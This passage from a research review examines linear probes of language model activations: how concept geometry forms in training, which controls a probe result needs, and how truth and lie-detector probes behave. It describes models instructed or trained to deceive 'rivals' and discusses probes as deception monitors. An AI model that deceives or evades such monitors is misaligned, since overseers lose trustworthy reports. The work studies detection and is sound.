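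The correlation with the semantic template rose early in training, in some models almost to 1, and later fell. The correlation with the label template kept rising over 10,000 passes through the data. Both trends were strongest in the largest models, so a lack of dimensions to separate the labels did not cause the early structure. That structure also appeared when Zhao and colleagues left out all pairs with the same label, which rules out clusters of identically labelled examples as the cause.

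In the second language, the classes of the subject and verb together determine the object, and some verb classes are much more common than others, as in real text. The third has a nested grammar marked by brackets, and a word's position in the tree determines whether that word fixes the category of the last word. The semantic structure showed the same rise and fall in both languages, but in the nested one it peaked later and was still faintly visible at the end, especially in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a hard grammar and a narrow network may both favour the simpler arrangement.

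### Why shared structure comes first

A simplified model shows where the early structure comes from. It learns one vector per input token, adds the vectors for an example's tokens, scales the sum to length one and compares it with a fixed direction for each label. The label directions form a simplex frame, so they contain no information about shared attributes.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the first step of gradient descent nevertheless moves the activations towards the semantic template. Suppose there are 100 examples per label, as in the first language, and that the attributes themselves are tokens. The first step moves a red circle towards the directions of the labels with these weights:

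| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red circle | 201 |
| Each other red label, and blue circle | 100 |
| All other labels | 0 |

All red examples contain the same vector for "red". Training on red squares moves this vector towards their label, which moves red circles too. Each ID vector is updated by only one example. In the long run, though, the IDs allow the model to place each example anywhere, and the best arrangement is then the same as in the unconstrained features model.

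In both this model and Yang and colleagues' linear network, shared structure comes first and one-hot labels later weaken it. In the linear network with one hidden layer, α falls only to 0.33 in the earlier example, whereas the token model loses all of its semantic structure if gradient descent reaches the optimum. This loss happens because the token model scales its activations to length one. Without that step, it keeps semantic structure even at convergence. Whether one-hot labels eventually erase a shared direction therefore depends on details of the architecture, not only on the labels and inputs.

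It is also unclear whether language models ever reach the later phase. The toy models were trained on the same few hundred or few thousand examples 10,000 times and made one prediction for each, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text about once. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with fresh data. If the later phase requires heavy repetition, the earlier phase may better describe real models.

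### Phases in OLMo and Pythia

Checkpoints of real models do show distinct phases, although not quite the same ones. Li and colleagues measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If p_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal axis, the effective number of dimensions is

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

The number of effective dimensions equals d when the variance is spread evenly over d axes. In Zhao and colleagues' first language, the semantic template has about 3.8 effective dimensions and the label template has 7, so the number rises there as semantic structure is lost.

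Li and colleagues followed the last-token activations for 15,000 texts through the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. During the first steps, while the learning rate was still increasing, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. The effective number of dimensions then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as variance concentrated along the leading axes. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. The largest OLMo-2 model they followed, with seven billion parameters, later showed signs of further expansion and contraction.

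The phases coincided with changes in what the Pythia models could do. During the expansion, their predictions came to resemble the statistics of short phrases in the training data, most closely near the end of that phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the contraction.

To find a cause, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear classifier. It went through all three phases only if some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, the number of dimensions grew and then levelled off. Both conditions hold for a language model's vocabulary. In the small classifier, the common classes separate first. The rare ones follow, and because there is no room for new directions, they reuse the strongest existing ones.

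The expansion in real models may correspond to the loss of semantic structure in the toy languages, but nothing in the toy languages corresponds to the contraction or to the partial return of category structure in Pythia and OLMo checkpoints. This is perhaps unsurprising, because Zhao and colleagues' first language had no rare labels and the larger models trained on it had enough dimensions.

For probes, the evidence is indirect. The effective number of dimensions summarizes the variance across all directions, so it can double while the direction for one concept stays the same. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's activations, the model's accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%, while removing the strongest directions had little effect. This matters for anyone looking for concepts among the leading axes, because much of what the model uses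 is in directions with little variance.

After pretraining, the same measure rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

### How far the theory reaches

The exact results cover two attributes in networks that are linear or have a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. They leave out concepts such as truth. If the input represents city and country separately, true and false statements have the same average, as the earlier example of swapped cities implies, so a linear network has no signal or interaction to amplify. A truth direction has to come from a nonlinear step, and in Ravfogel and colleagues' small models it appeared only after the model had memorised the facts.

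Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Principal Paths*, rely even more heavily on the inputs. They propose that concept directions already exist in a model's input token vectors and that the layers merely preserve them. They assume that changing a concept, such as from honest to dishonest, shifts every token's vector along one common direction. They then prove that this direction turns little from one layer to the next, provided that it dominates the differences between paired texts and that the effects of context are scattered. This may explain why a direction persists. But the input vector for "Sydney" is the same in a lie as in a true statement, so the assumption can hold for honesty only if honest and dishonest texts use different words.

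The endpoint law gives a definite prediction for any concept whose ratios νx and νy are known. If lies about capitals and lies about calendars differ from the truth along perpendicular directions in both the inputs and the next tokens, then both ratios are 1 and α stays at zero throughout training. Harmful requests on different topics may share vocabulary and often lead to the same opening words of a refusal, which would make both ratios small and α high, both early and late in training. These are inferences from the linear theory, and none of these studies measured either ratio for honesty or harm.

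## The view that good probe scores often reflect the test data

A probe's score depends on both the model and the examples that researchers use to fit and test the probe. The first three views explain only the model's part. Sceptics argue that the examples often matter more, so a probe for "honesty" may instead detect the wording of a prompt, a trace of fine-tuning or obedience to instructions. If so, there is no linear honesty concept for a theory to predict. The sceptics offer a simple mathematical argument and several experiments in which probes scored almost perfectly for a reason unrelated to the concept.

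### How many labellings a probe can fit

Suppose we label N activations +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A probe can separate them if it can solve

w·h_i + b = y_i for i = 1, …, N.

These N equations have d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the threshold b. If N is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution whatever the labels are, so a perfect score on the fitting data is no evidence that the probe has found the concept.

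With more points, some labellings become inseparable. Thomas Cover counted the separable ones in 1965. His formula, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates, gives for a probe with a threshold

2·Σ_{k=0}^{d} (N−1 choose k)

out of 2^N labellings. At N = 2(d + 1) this is exactly half of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 of its activations and half of all labellings of 8,194. Many probing datasets are smaller than that.

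Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that, for structured data, the number of labellings a linear probe can fit depends on how many dimensions the data span, not on the size of the surrounding space. If activations stayed within a 50-dimensional subspace, a probe would fail on most random labellings of well over 100 activations.

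Probes should be tested on held-out examples, where a probe trained on random labels should perform at chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports this check for probes of correctness in medical question answering. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.49 across all layers with shuffled labels. But the best layer with shuffled labels reached 0.62 in one case, so researchers who report only their best layer should choose it on separate data.

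Held-out examples also must not repeat the fitting data. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, researchers give each word a random label and subtract the probe's score on these labels from its score on the real ones. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can do well even on random labels if the same words occur in the fitting and test data, because it can memorise each word's label. The study therefore tested its probes of word-sequence statistics on sequences that never occurred in the fitting data.

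Shuffling labels breaks their link to the concept and to everything that correlates with it, so the check can't show which of these a probe detects. If honest answers are longer than dishonest ones, a probe that detects only length will pass. The medical study concludes from its check that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure, but the check rules out only a chance fit. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, therefore requires a second control, the best classifier one can build from surface features alone.

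### High scores from untrained networks

Even a good held-out score does not show that a network has learned the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, note that a network with random weights computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth property. In their simulation, each input depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide, matching its result on a trained network.

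The networks had quite different geometry. Kutluozen and colleagues measured it by predicting the activations from the two hidden numbers, the reverse of what a probe does. In networks with 1,024 units, the hidden numbers explained 99% of the activations' variance after training with strong weight decay and 78% after training without it, but only about 20% in untrained networks. The ordinary probe scored close to the maximum in all three kinds of network. The other views predict angles and variances, and researchers can't test those predictions with a probe score that is near its maximum.

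Kutluozen and colleagues then compared the vision model DINOv3 with an untrained copy. They used probes to find the positions of people and animals in scenes drawn in two visual styles, and centred the activations separately for each style.

| Correlation with true position | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Tested on the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

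Pretraining clearly added something that transfers, although a probe can already get a moderate score on an untrained network. The positions explained 28% of the variance in the pretrained model's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are far from having a "linear world model", in which the concepts account for most of the variance. A monitor doesn't need to meet nearly so strict a standard. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models gave better probe scores even though the positions explained a smaller share of their variance.

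### When a probe detects the fine-tuning

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* shows how a probe can pass most of these tests and still be hard to interpret. For each of five language models, the study fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. It used LoRA, which trains a small add-on (an adapter) and leaves the original weights unchanged. The probe's task was to identify which copy had produced a given activation.

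In four of the five models, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. With shuffled labels it performed at chance, and answer length explained almost none of the probe's performance. In the same four models, a probe fitted on one set of questions also scored at least 0.99 on exam questions from other subjects.

The study then trained two more adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to the difference between honesty and dishonesty. A probe told the two adapters apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. In an early version of this control, identical activations appeared in both the fitting and the test data, but the score stayed this high after the study corrected the problem. Fine-tuning therefore leaves traces that a probe can detect whatever the training data are about.

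According to the study, the honesty signal is largely separate from the fingerprint because the average cosine between the two directions was below 0.05. This argument is weak because each pair of adapters may differ in its own arbitrary way, so one pair's fingerprint need not resemble another's, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The transfer to exam questions does not show that the two are separate either, since an adapter can leave its fingerprint on any kind of question.

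When the study reworded 106 of the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The study interprets this as evidence that the probe depends on surface phrasing. But the probe did well on exam questions, which resemble the originals less than the reworded questions do. The study also mentions that the adapters in this test may have had a different configuration. That seems at least as likely an explanation, because a probe that had learned features specific to one pair of adapters would be expected to fail on another pair.

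A better experiment would fine-tune several honest and several dishonest copies, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Another option is to avoid comparing copies and run the same procedure on the unmodified models, which have no adapter to detect. This gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, which is lower than 1.000 but easier to interpret.

### When two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a different problem, which more data of the same kind cannot fix. In its experiments, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an "ally" or a "rival" then asks the model for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. If we fit a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer that the task prescribes. A probe for the prescribed answer would therefore have identical training data and be the same probe.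 The paper's term for this is perfect aliasing.

With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, and swapping positive and negative labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. So for one probe and one set of rival conversations,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

A truth score of 0.01 is the same result as a prescribed-answer score of 0.99. It does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. In a Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive every rival, the probe fitted only on allies scored 0.006 in the final layer, while a probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

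The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. But the probe cannot have worked by combining the speaker's role with the prescribed answer, because the true bit is the product of the two (in ±1 form), which no linear score can compute from them. The activations must therefore contain some direction for the bit itself, though it may only be copied from the prompt, where the bit is given. When an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is better evidence that the model had computed something.

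Aliasing fits the decomposition that Yang and colleagues use, although the study does not make this connection. Let t = ±1 be the true bit, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The prescribed answer is t·r. If the activation contains t·v_T + t·r·v_A, truth is the signal and the prescribed answer is the interaction between truth and role. If v_T and v_A are perpendicular, the parallelism score between the two roles is negative under Yang and colleagues' formula whenever the model encodes the prescribed answer more strongly than the truth. We might expect this in later layers, which prepare the answer. In the models the study followed layer by layer, the ally-fitted probes that failed in the final layer had worked in earlier ones. A theory of training geometry could in principle predict this reversal, so a probe that fails this way does not count against the theory.

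The choice between frozen and refitted probes can matter just as much. The study gave an unmodified Llama model 15 system prompts about how to treat rivals. It fitted one probe on ally conversations under one prompt, then applied it unchanged to the other 14, where its truth scores on rivals ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000. For one prompt, the frozen and refitted probes both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. The model and its activations were the same, so the difference came entirely from how each probe was fitted.

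Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. On the task where the model has to infer the bit, a probe trained on the simpler task and then frozen scored as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is safest.

### Matched controls for lie detectors

Similar problems affect probes from earlier research. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* notes that in several training sets for lie detectors, the system prompt alone reveals whether the answer is a lie. Its main control puts a true and a false answer after the same prompt, such as one that asks the model to be a conspiracy theorist, so the prompt gives the probe no clue. Many of the eight probes tested failed under this control.

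The study also introduces three datasets in which the true answer lacks a feature that usually accompanies truth. In one, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. A probe that detects disobedience will classify the true answer as a lie. In the other two datasets, the false answer is more likely, or it agrees with what the model's persona privately believes. All eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

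A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, passed all three tests. All the probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the earlier failures do not show that these models lack a linear truth direction.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Another objection is that a concept may have a real, orderly structure that is not a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. They call a structure irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle is irreducible, whereas latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated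 that the models use the circle to calculate with days, such as finding which day is two days after Saturday.

Engels and colleagues point out that the circle is still linear in one sense, because it lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace. A linear probe confined to that plane cuts the circle into two arcs, so it can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. It can make only 21 of the 63 possible divisions of seven days into two groups, whereas a probe could make all 63 if the days were arranged in a simplex frame.

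A linear probe can separate each day of the week from the others whether the days form a circle or a simplex. We therefore cannot use seven accurate probes of the form "is it Tuesday?" to determine which arrangement the days have. A theory that predicts only separability would be right in both cases, but it would leave out the fact that neighbouring days are close together in the circle.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten ways of locating concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days. They took random points from the region each method found, blended them into a model's activations and had another model grade the resulting text. A good region for animals, for example, should produce the whole range of animals and nothing else. The grades combine relevance, fluency, adherence to the original instruction and diversity, on a scale from 0 to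 2.

| Description of the concept | Score, Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|
| A single direction | 0.68–1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's average activation | 1.39 |
| A subspace centred on that average | 1.54–1.59 |

Much of the advantage came from the centre rather than the directions around it. In this small model, "animal" seems to be better described as a place in activation space than as a direction, but random points around the centre worked much less well in the other three models. The comparison is also somewhat biased against single directions, because the sampling rule draws positive and negative multiples equally often, so without a centre about half of the points lie on the opposite side from the concept. For days of the week, a curve through the seven days' averages scored highest in one of the larger models, Gemma-3-27B, but did worse than the centred subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B.

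These results concern steering, not reading, and Appapogu and colleagues accept that one direction often suffices to steer a two-valued concept such as refusal. Harm could be more like the concept of animals, since it includes different kinds, such as fraud, violence and self-harm. A probe for "harmful" would then capture only one direction in a larger structure, and that direction would depend on which kinds of harm the examples included.

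Researchers can check whether a linear boundary is enough by fitting a nonlinear probe to the same data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, a small neural network scored only 0.037 higher on average than the linear probe on held-out facts. A large gap would suggest that the concept is present in a nonlinear form, although a flexible probe may also learn the task on its own.

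### The evidence a readability claim needs

The sceptics are right that a high probe score alone is weak evidence about a model, but several results hold up under controls. Pretrained vision models still score higher than untrained ones when the visual style changes, and some linear probes still detect truth when it conflicts with obedience. A model's training determines which directions exist and how strong they are, and the examples used to fit a probe determine which mixture of those directions it learns. A theory of training can still be tested if the test separates these two effects.

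Each control rules out a particular alternative explanation.

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised its examples | Test on items absent from the fitting data; check that shuffled labels give chance |
| Any large network would allow the readout | Fit the same probe on an untrained copy |
| The probe reads length, vocabulary or the prompt | Match these between classes; compare with a classifier that sees only them |
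| The probe reads a fine-tuning fingerprint | Test on fine-tuned copies that played no part in the fitting |
| Another label coincides with the concept | Include cases in which the two labels disagree |
| The direction belongs to one context | Test frozen and refitted probes in a new context |
| The concept is not a single direction | Compare with subspaces and nonlinear probes |
| The model does not use the direction | Intervene, and check the effect on both classes |

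A claim that a concept is separable needs at least the first three controls, and the fourth if the experiment compares fine-tuned models. The stronger claim that the concept is linearly readable also needs cases where the labels disagree and a test in a new context. Only a claim that the model uses the concept needs an intervention. The comparison with other geometries matters most when a linear probe fails, or when someone claims that the concept is only one direction.

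Interventions need as much care as probes. When *The Truth Was Never Gone* pushed the activations of a model instructed to deceive rivals, the direction that read the truth best influenced the answers less than the ally-fitted direction did. The intervention changed how often the model told the truth when the bit was 1, but the model never told the truth when the bit was 0, whatever the strength. Adding the same vector in every conversation may just favour one answer. In the study of wrong answers, pushes strong enough to change the answers often made the model repeat words, so they were also uninformative.

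The control for coinciding labels is the hardest to apply to a real monitor. It requires labelled examples of deception, and developers may have none from a model they have not caught deceiving anyone. They can create examples by instructing or training a model to lie, but they must then assume that a lie the model tells unprompted would look similar.

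## Truth and honesty: predictions against evidence

Truth is the easiest alignment-relevant concept to study, because anyone can write thousands of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and label them without dispute. Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes, which is much harder to label. Researchers therefore have far more evidence about truth than about honesty, and that evidence does not automatically carry over.

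### What the four views imply

Ravfogel and colleagues predict that a model memorises facts first and encodes their truth later, with a longer delay when falsehoods are rarer. This is the only prediction about truth in the table that researchers made themselves. The other entries are inferences from the theories.

| View | When truth becomes readable | In which layers | How far a probe transfers |
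|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | No date, since truth is not a label | The last ones, if truth affects the next token | Poorly, unless "true" or "false" is the next token |
| Usefulness for later text | After the facts | After the model has recalled or computed the right answer | Between kinds of falsehood that occur together |
| Inputs, depth and time | Shared directions first, possibly weaker later | Alignment changes steadily with depth | Where true–false differences have more in common than not |
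| Test data | No prediction | Early layers can score well on surface features | Only where the same surface features go with truth |

After the full stop of an ordinary sentence, the next token rarely depends on whether the sentence was true. If the prompt then asks "Is this correct?", the next token is the verdict, which does depend on it. On the labels view, such a prompt should therefore make truth directions more alike across topics (first row).

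### Truth in larger models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To decide where to probe, they gave a model a false statement, such as "Chicago is in Canada", and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model called it true, so they fitted their probes to activations at the closing full stop.

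The geometry changed with model size. Some statements compared numbers using "larger", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and others used "smaller". In the smallest model, these statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. In the two larger models, probes fitted on both kinds of comparison classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy, even though the two topics have little in common.

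A truth probe might detect only how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this by fitting probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are improbable. For example, the model assigns a higher probability to the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" than to true versions that name another country. The truth probes must therefore detect something other than probability.

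Their interventions are harder to interpret. They moved activations along a probe's direction and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means between true and false city statements, including negated ones, scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. A logistic-regression probe fitted on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, though it classified about as accurately. But the difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, though it predicts truth poorly. The test statements were Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at about 0.95, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate a truth direction from a probability direction.

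The truth direction comes from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on a Llama-3.1-8B model with random weights and 1.0 on the pretrained model.

### Why negation reverses a probe

Early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suspected that a probe fitted on affirmative sentences partly detects close association between terms. Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first sentence is true. They therefore expected fitting a probe on both statements and their opposites to improve transfer, and it did.

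Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement about topic i as

a = μ_i + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ_i is the topic's average activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that reverses under negation.

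These are the signal and the interaction from Yang and colleagues' theory, with negation in place of colour. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the parallelism score between affirmative and negated statements therefore follows from that theory's formula:

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖t_P‖²/‖t_G‖².

Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using six topics such as city locations and chemical symbols. On topics left out of the fitting, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P misclassified almost every negated statement. The two main axes of truth-related variation roughly matched t_G and t_P, and adding sentences with "and" or "or" did not reveal a third axis of similar size.

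Their full classifier, which uses t_G and adjusts for negation and sentence length, generalized much better to new topics than to new grammar. It reached 94% on new topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression, and 75% on sentences joined by "and" or "or", where logistic regression reached 70%.

A probe can also use information outside t_G and t_P. True and false statements about cities remained separable after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, which suggests that some features track truth only within one topic. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports something similar for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where a single axis found without fitting a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.938 and a full linear probe reached 0.989.

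### How truth changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to their spread. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a transition at layer 12. A probe fitted on affirmative city statements was almost perfect from layer 4 on. On negated statements, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

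At layer 7, the reversing direction t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction t_G about 10%. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, the formula gives α ≈ −0.58. At layer 12 both explained about 33%, so α is about 0. In later layers t_G dominated and α became positive. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned.

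On the inputs view, we would expect α to change steadily with depth, although the view's exact results do not cover truth. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model suggests a more specific explanation, though they do not state it. The model compares the attribute it has recalled with the one in the text, and a match means the sentence is true only if the sentence is affirmative. A later step would have to account for the "not".

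Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Probes for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts became almost perfect in early to middle layers. Probes improved in much later layers for arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. This order makes sense if a model has to work out the answer before it can encode whether the stated answer is right.

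Probes transferred poorly as the number of steps grew. At layer 25, a probe fitted on counting over two cities, which needs no real counting, scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes fitted on one-step arithmetic did much worse on two-step arithmetic. However, the harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the harder questions. Some of the weak results for multi-step arithmetic may therefore come from questions it could not answer.

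Their comparison of prompts is a good test of the labels view. They presented statements either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. But the directions under differently worded questions were closely aligned, even when one asked for "true" or "false" and another for "yes" or "no". Probes fitted on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to the factual tasks without a question, but averaged 0.96 with one.

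We would expect this if an upcoming verdict gives different topics a common direction. But transfer to counting still failed with the question, and monitors usually run on text that nobody has asked the model to check.

### When truth becomes readable in pretraining

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, fitted linear probes on 360 checkpoints of one seven-billion-parameter model. They studied five concepts and used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to represent truth. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated for the rest of it. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

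The early rise is weak evidence about truth in particular, because accuracy followed the same course for all five concepts, including whether the case of 5% of the letters in a sentence had been randomly changed. Qian and colleagues also split sentences at random into fitting and test sets, which may have put answers to the same question in both.

Their steering experiment is more informative. They computed the difference between mean activations on truthful and untruthful examples at a checkpoint halfway through pretraining, then added it to the activations of a chat model fine-tuned from the fully pretrained model. The chat model's score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.37 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 reached with a direction from the chat model itself. A direction found halfway through pretraining can therefore still affect truthfulness after the rest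 of pretraining and fine-tuning.

The Pythia checkpoints partly support the idea that models encode truth after they memorise facts. Memorisation and probe scores mostly rose together, but the model's use of truth kept developing after most of the memorisation was over. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much less certain the model became after false statements than after true ones. This gap in entropy was 0.005 at step 1,000, 0.22 at step 3,000 and 0.42 at step 80,000. It then grew to about 0.52 by the end of training, while the share of correct completions rose only from 82% to 88%. Even in a one-layer transformer trained on English sentences, probe accuracy rose, dipped and rose again.

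*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger jumps. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested whether checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two recent families of open models, pick up what is true or only what sounds true. The prompt contained labeled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, and the test claims were surprising, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance on this test rose and fell repeatedly throughout pretraining, although accuracy on standard benchmarks was stable.

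A related test shows the model worked sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, then asks for a sum whose correct answer breaks the pattern. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Ordinary optimisation noise is an unlikely cause, because one more training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may decide which kind dominates.

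These tests measure behaviour, so truth may have been just as readable at the checkpoints that scored badly. The model might encode both what is true and what sounds true, and switch between them in its answers. Running both refitted and frozen probes on the same checkpoints, which are public, could settle this. Until someone does, there is little reason to be confident that readability changes smoothly over training.

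### Transfer between kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes transfer between five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were fitted on and transferred well to the other four, so the model's representations of these kinds of truth have much in common.

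They then tried to explain the scores from the angles between probes. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A modified cosine explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The ordinary cosine gives all 8,192 dimensions equal weight, although the data effectively vary along fewer than 100 of them.

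The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the modified cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. The covariance between the scores w_A·h and w_B·h on the test examples is w_AᵀΣw_B. Probe B was fitted on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely follow B's must also do well there. The formula also requires B, and therefore labelled examples from the new domain, so it can explain transfer only after the fact. This means the theories of training geometry have to predict both α and how activations spread.

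A probe fitted on all domains together did well in every domain, including on two kinds of lying where transfer from the five kinds of truth had failed. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists. A single direction does work in every domain, but it can do so by pointing between several unrelated directions, so the result does not show that the model has one common concept.

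Their other experiments suggest a mixture of general and domain-specific directions. They repeatedly removed the joint probe's direction and fitted another, and each of the first five directions classified all domains well. After removing four of these general directions, they still found directions that worked in one domain but fell towards chance in the others. Moving activations along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while moving them along the general one made it slightly worse. The model may therefore make little use of the direction that transfers best.

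### Questions that have no answer

An honest model should also recognise when it cannot answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested probes for unanswerable questions in six recent open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. A question can be unanswerable because a maths problem omits a quantity, a passage lacks the answer, or nobody knows the answer. The right response is much the same in each case, so if outputs determine the geometry, we would expect all three kinds to share one direction.

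| Fitted on → tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Maths → other maths dataset | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages → other passage dataset | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between maths and passages, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Between maths and one passage dataset, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Questions nobody can answer → maths | 0.46–0.57 |

The last row uses one dataset of each kind. Its apparent evidence for a separate direction may reflect word frequencies, since a classifier using only those identified the questions nobody can answer with an AUROC of 0.94. After Kamiński and colleagues removed from the activations whatever word frequencies could predict, transfer to maths rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They leave open whether the direction is separate, which seems right.

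Conversations that revealed a task one detail at a time were a harder test for probes fitted on single questions. The probes had to detect when the model had enough information, and in the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested, they scored only 0.20 to 0.55. In 74–98% of conversations they indicated that the information was complete too early, by one to two turns on average. Probes fitted on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a word-frequency classifier did equally well. A monitor fitted on single questions would therefore be unreliable in conversation, which is how people actually use chat models.

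### A truth probe need not detect a lie

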